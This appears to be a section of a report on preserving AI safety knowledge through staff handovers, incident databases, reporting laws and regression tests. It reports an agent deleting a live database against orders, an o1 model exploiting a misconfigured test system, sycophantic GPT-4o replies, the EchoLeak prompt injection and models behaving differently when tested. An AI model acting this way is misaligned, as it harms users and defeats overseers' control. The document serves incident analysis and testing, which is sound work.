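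GAO blamed the delays and extra costs only partly on forgetting. It thought that NNSA might have avoided them by following its own plan. NNSA knew in advance that it lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities, and it sensibly planned to build a new plant early, practise in an existing pilot plant, and consider developing a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, NNSA did not use the pilot plant as planned, and the substitute came only at a late stage.

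The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation treats Fogbank as a case of bad management and denies that GAO showed a lack of technical expertise. An NNSA spokesman, in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, also denied that the department had lost its crucial skills. However, in answers published by the Center, NNSA accepted that retirements had made it harder to restart production, but said that it had solved the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

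These accounts are compatible if the departures created the difficulty and poor management made it expensive. Still, Fogbank is a weaker argument for keeping people than its fame suggests. GAO blamed sparse records as well as departures, so better notes might have saved much of the money. NNSA also eventually made the material again after losing most of its original experts.

### Whether the knowledge is merely unwritten

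Someone who thinks keeping records matters more than retaining staff could accept all these cases and reply that most tacit knowledge is just knowledge nobody has bothered to write down. If so, a company should spend money on writing things down before it pays for long handovers.

Collins's sapphire study gives this objection considerable support. He listed secrets, things experts do not think to mention, skills they can convey only by showing, and important steps they take without noticing. His last category was abilities, such as speaking one's native language grammatically, that people acquire by imitation and may never be able to explain fully. Collins saw none of this last kind pass between Moscow and Glasgow, because physicists in both places already shared it. Most of what Chekhov taught could go into a manual today.

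But Chekhov could hardly have written that manual before he went to Glasgow. A difficult experiment has an indefinite number of details, and he did not know which ones his hosts were getting wrong. He and the Glasgow group found out by working together. This suggests that the newcomer should write the guide, ideally during or just after the handover, because the newcomer knows what was surprising.

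The objection is strongest for settled techniques. As scientists come to understand an experiment, they can describe more of it or build equipment that does the delicate part for them. But Collins points out that new experiments keep going through a stage when nobody fully understands them and scientists can pass on some of the skill only in person. Much AI safety work is at that stage because developers keep releasing models that behave in unfamiliar ways.

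Collins also proposed that scientists report how hard a result was to get, which would improve the written record with little effort. In his imaginary example, a team needed 17 months and about 165 runs to succeed the first time, and now needs around seven runs for each new sample. An evaluation team could likewise record how many attempts and prompt changes it took before a model showed a dangerous ability, so that whoever tests the next model knows not to give up too soon.

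### How far the argument applies to AI safety

The argument fits AI safety best when someone has to judge whether an evaluation result is real. Most mistakes in the sapphire experiment made the Q look too low, since a crystal can lose energy in many ways and hardly anything makes it ring too long. Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar weakness. A model may fail to carry out a simulated cyberattack because it lacks the skill, or because the tester wrote a poor prompt or set up a tool badly. A tester who stops before finding such mistakes will report that the model is safer than it is. Scores can also be too high, for instance if the model saw the answers during training, so an evaluator has to know when to doubt a result in either direction. A new evaluator can learn this by working alongside someone who has misread such results before.

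Safety staff also read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test. Two people can read the same transcript and compare what they noticed, and the senior one can point to the sentence that seems wrong. The Glasgow physicists learned to judge the band of grease in a similar way. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off were using similar judgement, and a junior colleague sitting with them could have asked which replies gave them that feeling.

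Red-teaming is a more mixed case. A prompt that breaks a safeguard is text, so a newcomer can copy it exactly and try it on the next model, which nobody could do with Chekhov's greased thread. The experienced attacker's advantage is knowing what to try when the old prompts stop working. Safety teams can probably write down a larger share of their knowledge than a physics laboratory can, because much of their material is already digital.

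Knowledge about AI safety may also go out of date sooner than knowledge about weapons design. Ten years of training made sense for weapons designers because the physics of an explosion doesn't change, but a tester's intuitions about one language model may be wrong for its successor. Knowledge of users, such as what OpenAI's staff learned from Replika, probably lasts longer.

### Remedies and their costs

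The most direct remedy is to appoint a successor before the expert leaves and have them do the job together. The company pays two salaries for one post and loses some of the expert's remaining time. It also needs notice, which it won't get if the expert resigns suddenly or if it dismisses them. The Glasgow case suggests that a single handover week is too short. The group failed after both visits in 1998, struggled alone for months, and succeeded only when Chekhov came back. A company could similarly pay former staff to return after a few months, once their successors have run into difficulties, though this is hardly possible if they have joined a competitor.

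Apprenticeship spreads the same effort over years, so that no departure removes the only person who can do a task. The main drawback is the demand on experts' time. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests for talks and conference appearances had halted his development programme for a year, and Grimbledon became less accessible as enquiries increased. The best evaluators at an AI company are probably busiest just before a launch, when a newcomer would learn most from watching them. Mentorship programmes such as MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with established ones, provide some of this training for the whole field. They can teach someone how to choose a research question or doubt a result, but a trainee outside a company will not learn why its launch process has a particular check.

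An exit interview takes only a few hours, but it recovers only what the departing researcher thinks to mention and the interviewer thinks to ask about. If a weapons designer could not get his knowledge into a textbook, an evaluator is unlikely to convey much in an afternoon of general questions. It would be more useful to have the departing researcher and the successor separately assess the same recent test result, then record where they disagreed and why.

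Companies can also pay people to stay, which works for staff who would otherwise leave for a better offer. It would probably not have kept Jan Leike or Mrinank Sharma, who both described disagreements over priorities or values. OpenAI's old non-disparagement terms protected the company's reputation but did not preserve what departing employees knew.

With rotation, a company deliberately moves people on so that more of them learn the job. OpenAI chose one-year rotating terms for the leadership of its Safety Advisory Group. After a few years, several people would have run the group, and a new leader could ask any of them why it decided an earlier case as it did. Rotation also gives newcomers a chance to question habits that no longer serve a purpose, like the TEA laser builders' belief in precise electrodes.

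The drawback of one-year terms is that each leader hands over at about the time they have mastered the work. A year may include several launches, but serious failures are rare enough that a leader might never have to deal with one. The weapons designers' five years is too strict a standard, since OpenAI can choose leaders who already know the company well. It could also keep each outgoing leader on the committee for a second year, though this would take more senior staff time. But rotation builds a reserve of experienced people only if they stay at the company afterwards, and Sandhini Agarwal, who led the group when OpenAI announced the one-year terms, has already left.

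## The view that failures should be recorded and shared

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who advised the British company ICI on safety, held that organisations have no memory, because only people remember and they move on. In *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) he described companies that investigated an accident, wrote it up, and had much the same accident years later, once the staff who remembered it had gone. Kletz assumed that staff would leave, so he wanted companies to attach to every rule the reason for it and an account of the accident behind it, and to keep telling newcomers about old accidents. He also advised engineers never to remove equipment until they knew why it was there, which is advice they can follow only if someone recorded the reason.

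Kletz was mostly concerned with what a company forgets about its own plants. Sean McGregor applied a similar argument to a whole industry in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the founding paper of the AI Incident Database. He argued that aviation and other mature industries record their failures, whereas AI systems were harming people "without a collective memory of their failings", so companies kept making the same mistakes. Any number of people can read a shared record, including people who work for a rival or have not yet joined the field. This is a clear advantage over apprenticeship, which required Chekhov, the Russian physicist, to travel to Glasgow to teach one laboratory.

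### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to pass such warnings between airlines, and had NASA run it.

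Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send NASA a confidential account of anything that seemed unsafe, including their own mistakes. NASA cannot punish them. The FAA can fine pilots or suspend their licences, but it promises not to do so for an unintentional breach of the rules if the pilot reports it within ten days. The promise does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate breaches, and it does not apply to pilots whom the FAA has found at fault in the previous five years.

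Experienced aviation analysts read the reports, looking first for dangers that need a quick response. They may phone the reporter to clear up a detail. They then remove anything that would identify the people involved and send back the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing. If a report reveals a hazard such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, but cannot order them to. The anonymous accounts go into a public database, and a newsletter retells some of them for working pilots, much as Kletz recommended.

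NASA warns that these aviation reports cannot show how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common, and *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same rule for its catalogue of AI failures. Nobody knows how many events go unreported. The incentive to report also varies. Pilots who know that radar recorded them straying from their assigned altitude have more reason to report it and seek immunity than pilots whose mistakes left no trace. A rise in reports might mean that flying has become more dangerous, that there are more flights, or that more pilots have heard of the scheme. The reports are still useful, because one clear account of a misleading chart is reason enough to fix the chart.

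Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI. NASA's system would be hard to copy exactly. Pilots fear losing their licences to the FAA, so the FAA can reassure them, but AI engineers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to worry about their employer, and the employer about being sued, so an AI version would have to offer a different kind of protection.

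### Databases built from news reports

An incident database is a structured, searchable collection of incident records. McGregor's covers alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. It held 874 incidents on 13 January 2025, according to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), and 1,460 when Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) described it in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Anyone can submit a report, which is usually a news article. But 123 named people had sent 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and anonymous contributors had sent the rest, so this public record depends on a fairly small group.

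Human editors decide whether a submission describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early record about a warehouse robot in New Jersey that punctured a can of bear repellent. The editors wrote a title and a one-sentence summary reporting that 24 Amazon workers went to hospital, and attached news reports that put the number needing treatment at 54. Records also list the organisations involved, the system's purpose and who was harmed. The editors check that a report fits the database's definition of an incident, but they do not investigate the event. The summary doesn't explain how the robot came to pierce the can, which an engineer would need to know to prevent a repeat.

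The database has optional classifications that could help identify causes. One labels the system's goal, its method and the technical reason for the failure, and marks each label as known or potential. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that only 188 of the more than 750 incidents then in the database had these labels. A separate classification of harms covered 214. Two years later, Sidhu and colleagues found that no classification covered the whole collection.

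Any database would have some of the problems the editors faced. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when that incident began, or when it ended for families whose children went into care. It can also be hard to tell whether a failure has been repeated. If one self-driving car crashes after braking for no reason and another of the same model crashes after misreading a stop sign, the two crashes look like the same failure when news reports leave out the causes.

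The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that relies much more on automation. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. The monitor also automatically labels the type and severity of harm, the people affected and the place. It contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues examined it.

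The OECD's higher total does not mean it has found six times as many real events. Its software considers articles in four-day windows, so a story that resurfaces a week later can be counted as a new incident. It also picks up articles about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

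Both collections miss far more incidents than they double-count. Before an incident can be added, somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and tell a journalist or an editor. A chatbot's shocking reply to an American user may go viral within hours, but if a lender's model gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, the lender may replace the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

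As in aviation, a count of incidents cannot give a rate. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate one for conversations in which American users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They relied largely on figures published by OpenAI, and estimated that there were about 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. On these estimates, total harm grew while the average conversation became safer. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve over the same period, which on its own would suggest the growth in harm but not the improvement in the average conversation. The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

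The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to label them by cause, severity and type of risk. The causal labels cover whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. These labels make the collection easier to search, for instance for unintended harm after release. But the tracker can't supply a technical cause that the original news reports left out.

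### One record in the Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues' registry covers AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a web browser or a command line. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and other incident databases, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each event needs a source the curator could open and a verbatim quotation that establishes what happened. They set aside 52 leads that did not meet this requirement.

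In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing software, reportedly deleted a customer's live database. A code freeze was in force, and the user had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The registry codes the event roughly as follows. Labels with an asterisk follow from the registry's coding rules, and Kumar and colleagues state the rest explicitly.

| Field | Entry for the Replit deletion |
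|---|---|
| Identifier | AIR-2025-0061, which the registry will never reassign |
| Kind of AI | Generative* |
| Causal role | The agent acted, as opposed to being a target or advising a person who acted* |
| Realised harm | True, because somebody lost real data |
| How it became public | As a safety failure, the label for events with no attacker* |
| Autonomy | Semi-autonomous: the agent ran several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task the user had given it |
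| Part of the system involved | Coding agent* |
| Trigger | The agent's own action, with no adversary* |
| Tool access | Unknown, as in all 487 records |

The most informative entries are those for harm and autonomy. In June 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called EchoLeak, in which a crafted email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. The registry marks the harm as demonstrated but not realised, because nobody documented harm to a customer. This distinction keeps readers from counting a researcher's demonstration and a destroyed database as the same kind of event.

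One person assigned or settled the first set of labels, and a second person checked all 487 records. The second reviewer could see the existing labels, so the check might have caught mistakes, but it does not show that two people working separately would agree. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how dangerous agents appear. The registry often leaves a field unknown because the source lacks the information. For 390 records, the sources do not establish whether a safeguard held or failed.

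Even with these gaps, the registry can show what a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker has planted an instruction in something an agent reads. The registry has 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. A company that tested its coding agent only with InjecAgent would therefore never check for what happened at Replit.

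### What only the developer can record

The registry entry does not explain why the agent disregarded its instructions, and probably no outsider could. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request or a tool with too many permissions. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking an input. Ezell and colleagues do not claim that agents think as people do.

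An investigator needs activity logs to tell these apart. The logs include the user's prompts, the developer's standing instructions, any web pages or emails the agent read, its written reasoning and the actions it took. In the Replit case, a log could show whether the order to change nothing was still in the text the model was working from when it deleted the database. Engineers should look at the software that feeds text to the model if the order was no longer there, and at the training if it was. Investigators should treat the written reasoning with some caution, since a model's stated reasons do not always match the process that produced its answer.

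An investigator also needs the exact version and settings of the model, a history of recent changes, and details of the tools, including any errors they returned. Ezell and colleagues lacked this evidence when they examined EchoLeak. They could work out from public advisories that Copilot's filters had let the malicious email through, but not whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden instructions as hostile or had recognised them and complied anyway. They also could not judge whether Microsoft's repair had dealt with the underlying cause.

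Much of this material is private, so Ezell and colleagues propose that developers include redacted logs and version details in an incident report and keep the complete logs for investigators. But developers may not keep the logs for long. When they wrote, Anthropic kept prompts and answers for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some approved customers could have nothing stored. These limits protect users' privacy, but they also mean a company can lose the evidence about a failure even if everyone who worked on it is still there.

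Companies also have legal reasons not to record their failures. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, admits that the network of corporate and government contributors he had hoped for has not appeared. An honest account of how a product hurt someone would be especially useful to a claimant's lawyer, and a court can order the company to hand it over. He points to a March 2026 verdict in which a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about two thousand other lawsuits awaiting the result.

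McGregor suggests that a company's own lawyers translate its incidents into engineering requirements, worded to avoid adding to its liability. This would get the lessons into the product, but it could also produce the kind of rule Kletz warned about, one that no longer comes with an account of the incident behind it.

### System cards, postmortems and Krakovna's list

Companies publish some records themselves, including system cards, which are the fullest accounts most outsiders will see of how a developer tested a model. These cards can include near misses that journalists would not have discovered. OpenAI's card for its o1 models (2024) describes a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model explored the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the target and read the answer. People who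 build such exercises can learn from this to secure the systems around the test too.

Still, a system card is a poor substitute for an incident record. The developer chooses what goes in, and has reason to present its safeguards favourably. It usually finishes the card before launch, when most users haven't yet had a chance to find anything wrong. It can also release smaller updates without a card.

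A postmortem starts from a failure, so it can explain problems the developer could not foresee when writing the system card. OpenAI's two accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update are unusually informative because they cover the decision to launch as well as the training. Other explanations are much shorter. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and the company attributed this to a change in the chatbot's standing instructions. That explains how the failure happened, but a rival trying to avoid a similar one would also need to know how the change got past xAI's checks. Developers tend to publish a postmortem when a failure is already public and embarrassing, which leaves out most near misses.

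An early catalogue of AI failures avoided many of these problems because the failures it listed were mostly harmless. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of examples of specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as literally stated but defeats the purpose. In one, an agent playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. In another, a program playing Tetris paused the game just before it lost. Krakovna drew on earlier collections and invited suggestions through a form, but she maintained the list largely by herself.

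The list was cheap to run, and it let newcomers search stories that researchers had been sharing informally. Failures like the simulated boat's injured nobody, so contributors had little reason to worry about lawyers. The same method would work less well for failures in commercial products, because the people who know the details usually aren't free to share them. The list also depends on one person's continued interest, as much of the field's memory seems to.

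### What the law requires

Governments can compel companies to report failures they would not share voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that supply or use high-risk systems must tell national authorities within two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted, ten days if someone dies, and 15 days in other cases. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so for now the duty to report falls mainly on developers of the most powerful general-purpose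 models.

California's SB 53 applies only to the largest developers, who must report death or injury resulting from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control over a model, and any harm from a catastrophic risk. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues note that this last clause can apply before anyone is harmed, which brings it closer to a near-miss rule than anything in the EU's definition. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office gave the deadline as 72 hours.

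These laws would leave much of what safety staff learn unreported. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not have met California's definition, because nobody stole the model and it did not escape control or deceive OpenAI. The laws also do not create a shared record. European reports go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to combine or publish them, and no requirement to publish reports in California or New York. A regulator could learn that two companies had the same failure without either company finding out about the other.

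American federal law imposes no general duty to report AI incidents, although the road safety regulator collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. The Food and Drug Administration gathers reports of harmful reactions to medicines, but no federal agency has a similar job for AI. In June 2026 members of Congress introduced a bill, H.R. 9333, that would define terms such as *incident* and *hazard* and set out steps towards federal reporting. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents. Companies already share software vulnerabilities through established channels, and reporting one is less likely to look like an admission that a product has hurt somebody. But a security scheme would mostly leave out failures like Replit's, where nobody attacked anything.

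### The time it takes to write things down

Safety researchers who expect powerful AI soon may feel they cannot spare the time for this. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that someone who expects artificial general intelligence to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing." David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reports that researchers outside universities told him they did not publish in academic venues because they were too busy, did not know how to write such papers, and already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

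Hilton and Krueger were talking about research papers, which can take months, but a useful incident record may need only a few paragraphs. Expecting AI to advance quickly is also a weaker excuse for not writing one than it seems. If a company releases several models a year, a note about a misleading test could save researchers there time within months. Researchers who already work with everyone they want to talk to will need a written record once some of those colleagues leave.

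Getting permission to share a record may take longer than writing it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed the company's publications, and that people avoided projects they did not expect to get through it. An internal note can skip most of this review, but it helps only one company. Safety teams will therefore tend to write records for their successors that other developers never see, unless their employers agree in advance on a kind of report that needs little or no review.

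Aviation keeps reporting easy by having NASA's analysts do most of the work. At AI companies, a researcher could similarly write a few lines about what happened, and a specialist could add the logs, the model version and the labels. Even a short description seems to be useful. Russo and colleagues trained software to match new reports to existing entries in the AI Incident Database. Adding a description to the title improved the software's rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points, and short descriptions worked slightly better than long ones. The study tested only whether the software could find the right incident, not whether a short note is enough to explain one.

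Automatic monitoring can reduce the effort further, but it misses a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Logs also don't usually contain the reason a team chose one safeguard over another, or what made a tester suspicious of a good score. Someone who was there has to write this down, preferably in the same week, while they still remember what they expected to see.

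## The view that lessons should be built into tests and tools

Even a good incident record helps only if somebody reads it, and an engineer preparing a launch may not know it exists. Some people would therefore turn each lesson into an automated check, such as a regression test, that runs at every release. After the person who learned the lesson leaves, the test will still catch a new model that makes the same mistake.

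Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, argue for this view from chip design, where engineers keep in their heads details such as the reason for an exception to a timing rule or a workaround for one manufacturing process. When an engineer left, colleagues had usually picked up some of this through code review, mentoring and debugging sessions. An AI agent learns nothing this way, so Lee and colleagues describe the loss as binary. If nobody encoded the expertise in a form AI can use, they write, "no amount of model improvement can recover" it. They want organisations to write their constraints, specifications and acceptance criteria in machine-readable formats.

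Lee and colleagues offer no measurements, and "binary" seems too strong. The Australian physicists reported rediscovering the sapphire technique without a visit from Moscow, and an AI agent that can run experiments might also rediscover lost knowledge. But rediscovery takes time, and in safety work it may mean repeating the original failure. Lee and colleagues also warn that designers who hand too much of their work to AI lose the ability to check it, so a company could end up with many tests that hardly anyone there can repair.

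### From a failure to a regression test

An engineer writing a regression test for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update would start by reproducing the failure. She would collect the conversations that users complained about, such as the one about the soggy cereal cafe. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so she would run each conversation many times on the April version. She would also need the original system prompt, because OpenAI changed it soon after the launch.

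The company has to keep a copy of the faulty model for this. A regression test should fail that model and pass one that behaves acceptably, and nobody can confirm the failure once the faulty model is gone. An acceptable model is hard to find in this case, since Sam Altman thought that the March version was too sycophantic as well.

The engineer would then isolate the trigger by changing one thing at a time. She could present the cafe as somebody else's idea, then as the user's own, then as one the user has just quit a job to pursue. If the praise increases each time, the model is responding to how much the user has at stake. She could also switch ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and off, because OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

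Finding the cause in training is a separate and more expensive job. OpenAI suspected a combination of changes, and confirming this would mean retraining the model with different changes left out. A regression test doesn't depend on finding the cause, since it only has to detect the behaviour if it returns. But the engineer has to run it on the finished model, because running it on each change separately could have missed the problem in April.

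Whoever writes the scored test has to build the testers' judgement into it. A test of whether a model sticks to a correct fact when the user disputes it would be easy to write, but it would miss much of what went wrong in April, when the model praised poor ideas and fed people's anger. The engineer also needs written guidance for grading open-ended replies. In the cafe example, a kind reply might pass if it names at least one serious weakness in the plan, and fail if it offers only encouragement. Two experienced testers could grade the same hundred replies separately and rewrite the guidance wherever they disagree, which would force them to put into words what had "felt" slightly off. The test also needs some ideas that deserve praise, or a developer could pass it by making the model harsh.

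Somebody then has to choose the failure rate at which a launch stops, preferably before the results arrive. Statistics can show how precisely a test measures that rate, but not how much flattery is tolerable. With an agreed limit on sycophancy, OpenAI's testers would have had a number to support their concerns in April 2025, although a manager determined to launch could still have waived the limit.

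The test also needs an owner to repair it when other software changes, investigate surprising results and explain to the launch team what a failure means. A company should probably assign this job to a role as well as a named person, and reassign it explicitly in every reorganisation. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams so often that a test assigned only to "the alignment team" could easily have been left without an owner.

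Finally, the owner has to review the test and sometimes retire it. If every new model passes, the test may have become too easy, or its prompts may have leaked into the training data. A new product feature can also allow the failure to happen in a way that the old prompts do not cover. When the owner retires a test, she should record the incident behind it and why she dropped it, for the same reason that Trevor Kletz wanted companies to keep the story behind every rule.

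Anthropic did something similar after a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model can complete only by breaking the permitted limits, so testers can see whether it does. Like all regression tests, these were added after the damage had occurred.

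### How many prompts a test needs

A release threshold is useful only if the test is large enough to tell a good model from a bad one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the current model fails a sycophancy test in 2% of conversations and the proposed replacement fails in 5%. For a failure rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It gives these margins, in percentage points:

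| Prompts per model | Model that fails 2% of the time | Model that fails 5% of the time | Difference of 3 points between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±2.7 | ±4.3 | ±5.1 |
| 1,000 | ±0.9 | ±1.4 | ±1.6 |

With 1,000 prompts, the better model's range is 1.1% to 2.9% and the worse model's is 3.6% to 6.4%, so the engineer can be confident that the replacement is worse. With 100 prompts, she would be comparing two failures with five, and the gap could easily be luck. The formula also works badly with so few failures, putting the bottom of the better model's range below zero, which is impossible.

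The size of the test matters for the launch decision too. If the limit is a 3% failure rate, a model whose true failure rate is 5% will pass a 100-prompt test about one time in four, but a 1,000-prompt test less than one time in a hundred.

The prompts also have to differ from one another. The engineer learns less from ten rewordings of each of 100 situations than from 1,000 separate situations, because a model that handles one wording well will probably handle the others. Even a large test can miss rare failures. A model that passes all 1,000 prompts could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, or about 3,000 bad replies in a million similar conversations.

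These calculations are simple, but people who write tests do not always make them. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* draws on eight months of maintaining more than 70 shared tests. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive had to work out how often to repeat a question and how to compare models while allowing for uncertainty. If a team builds those methods into its testing software, a newcomer gets the margin of error without remembering to ask for it.

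### Inspect, Petri and Bloom

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is free software for building and running such tests. The institute released it in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, a non-profit. An Inspect test has three parts. The dataset holds the prompts, each with an ideal answer or guidance for grading. The solver gets an answer from the model, and may ask a single question or run a long task with tools. The scorer grades the answer by matching text or using another model, and can report a standard error alongside the average.

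Each part records a human decision. The dataset reflects somebody's view of which situations matter, the scorer defines what counts as a failure, and the solver sets how hard to try. In one hacking exercise in Inspect's documentation, the model gets three attempts and at most 30 messages. Somebody chose those limits, and looser ones might reveal an ability that these miss. Chekhov's willingness to keep adjusting the crystal for days was the same kind of knowledge. Later users of the test inherit the numbers, but not the reasons for them unless the author wrote those down.

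Software also contains decisions that its users may not notice. With one of Inspect's standard scorers, the model under test grades its own answers unless the user names another model. This default is convenient for checking facts about computer security but would be a poor choice for a sycophancy test, because a model that flatters people may not mark down flattery when grading. Inspect keeps the full transcripts, so a careful tester could spot the problem by reading some.

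Inspect Evals is a shared collection of tests written for Inspect. One of them checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure to lie. A team that borrows this test benefits from its author's work without meeting the author. But keeping the tests usable takes a lot of work. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains that the collection grew from a handful of examples to more than 120 evaluations, and that maintaining their quality in one package was "not sustainable". Users wanted results that stayed reproducible for years, but fixing the version of every piece of supporting software created conflicts between tests. Thorough checks on each submission made the tests more reliable but discouraged people from contributing.

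Since 8 May 2026, contributors have kept new tests in their own repositories, and the collection lists where to find them, so updating one test can no longer break another. But contributors must now also maintain these tests, and if one of them changes jobs, the collection may point to code that nobody maintains. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* asks anyone who finds a fault in a test to upload logs that show it, so that the maintainers can work out the cause. A safety team that relies on a shared test for launch decisions would be wise to keep its own copy and make someone on the team responsible for it.

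Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, depends less on fixed prompts. An auditor model plays out a scenario with the model under test over several turns, adapting to its replies. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK institute has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research.

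Humans decide two parts of Petri, the starting scenarios and the judge's criteria. The scenarios record what experienced researchers think is worth trying, and the criteria record what they consider bad. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. Because the auditor improvises, Petri can find a failure that no fixed prompt would have triggered. Improvising also makes Petri a less exact regression test, since two models never face quite the same conversation and part of any difference in their scores may come from the auditor.

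A model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish, which runs the audit with the standing instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use. Dish stores a lesson about misleading tests, so people who install it benefit without having made the mistake themselves. The third version also connects Petri to Bloom, another Anthropic tool. Petri searches broadly for problems, while Bloom examines one chosen behaviour in depth. Bloom therefore mainly stores a decision about which behaviour is worth examining and how to describe it. After the GPT-4o update, a team could have used Petri to look for related problems and Bloom to measure sycophancy itself.

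In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic's stated reason was that people would trust the results more if no AI company controlled the tool. The move should also help preserve institutional memory, because Petri no longer depends on one company's priorities or on which of its researchers stay.

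### Agent skills

A test can only show that something is wrong. A person, or increasingly an AI agent, still has to know how to investigate it, and an agent skill is a way to store that procedure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a skill. The main document contains instructions in ordinary language. Supporting resources may include templates, examples, reference documents or scripts. The conditions for use, often a short description, let an agent judge whether the skill fits its task, so it can load the full instructions only when it needs them.

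A departing tester could write a skill for checking a chatbot's personality. In the description, the tester might tell the agent to use the skill whenever a new version is ready to test. The instructions would cover which conversations to try first, what to do if the model seems too agreeable, and when to stop and ask a person. The tester could attach the grading guidance, some transcripts from April 2025 and a script that runs the sycophancy test in Inspect. Inspect's documentation already recommends a set of skills that coding agents can use to monitor a running test and read its logs.

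Zhou and colleagues distinguish skills that experts write from skills that software extracts from an agent's past work. Experts can state exceptions and safety rules precisely, but they write slowly and have to keep the skills up to date. Extraction is faster and can use failed attempts as well as successes, but somebody still has to check that the extracted lessons are correct.

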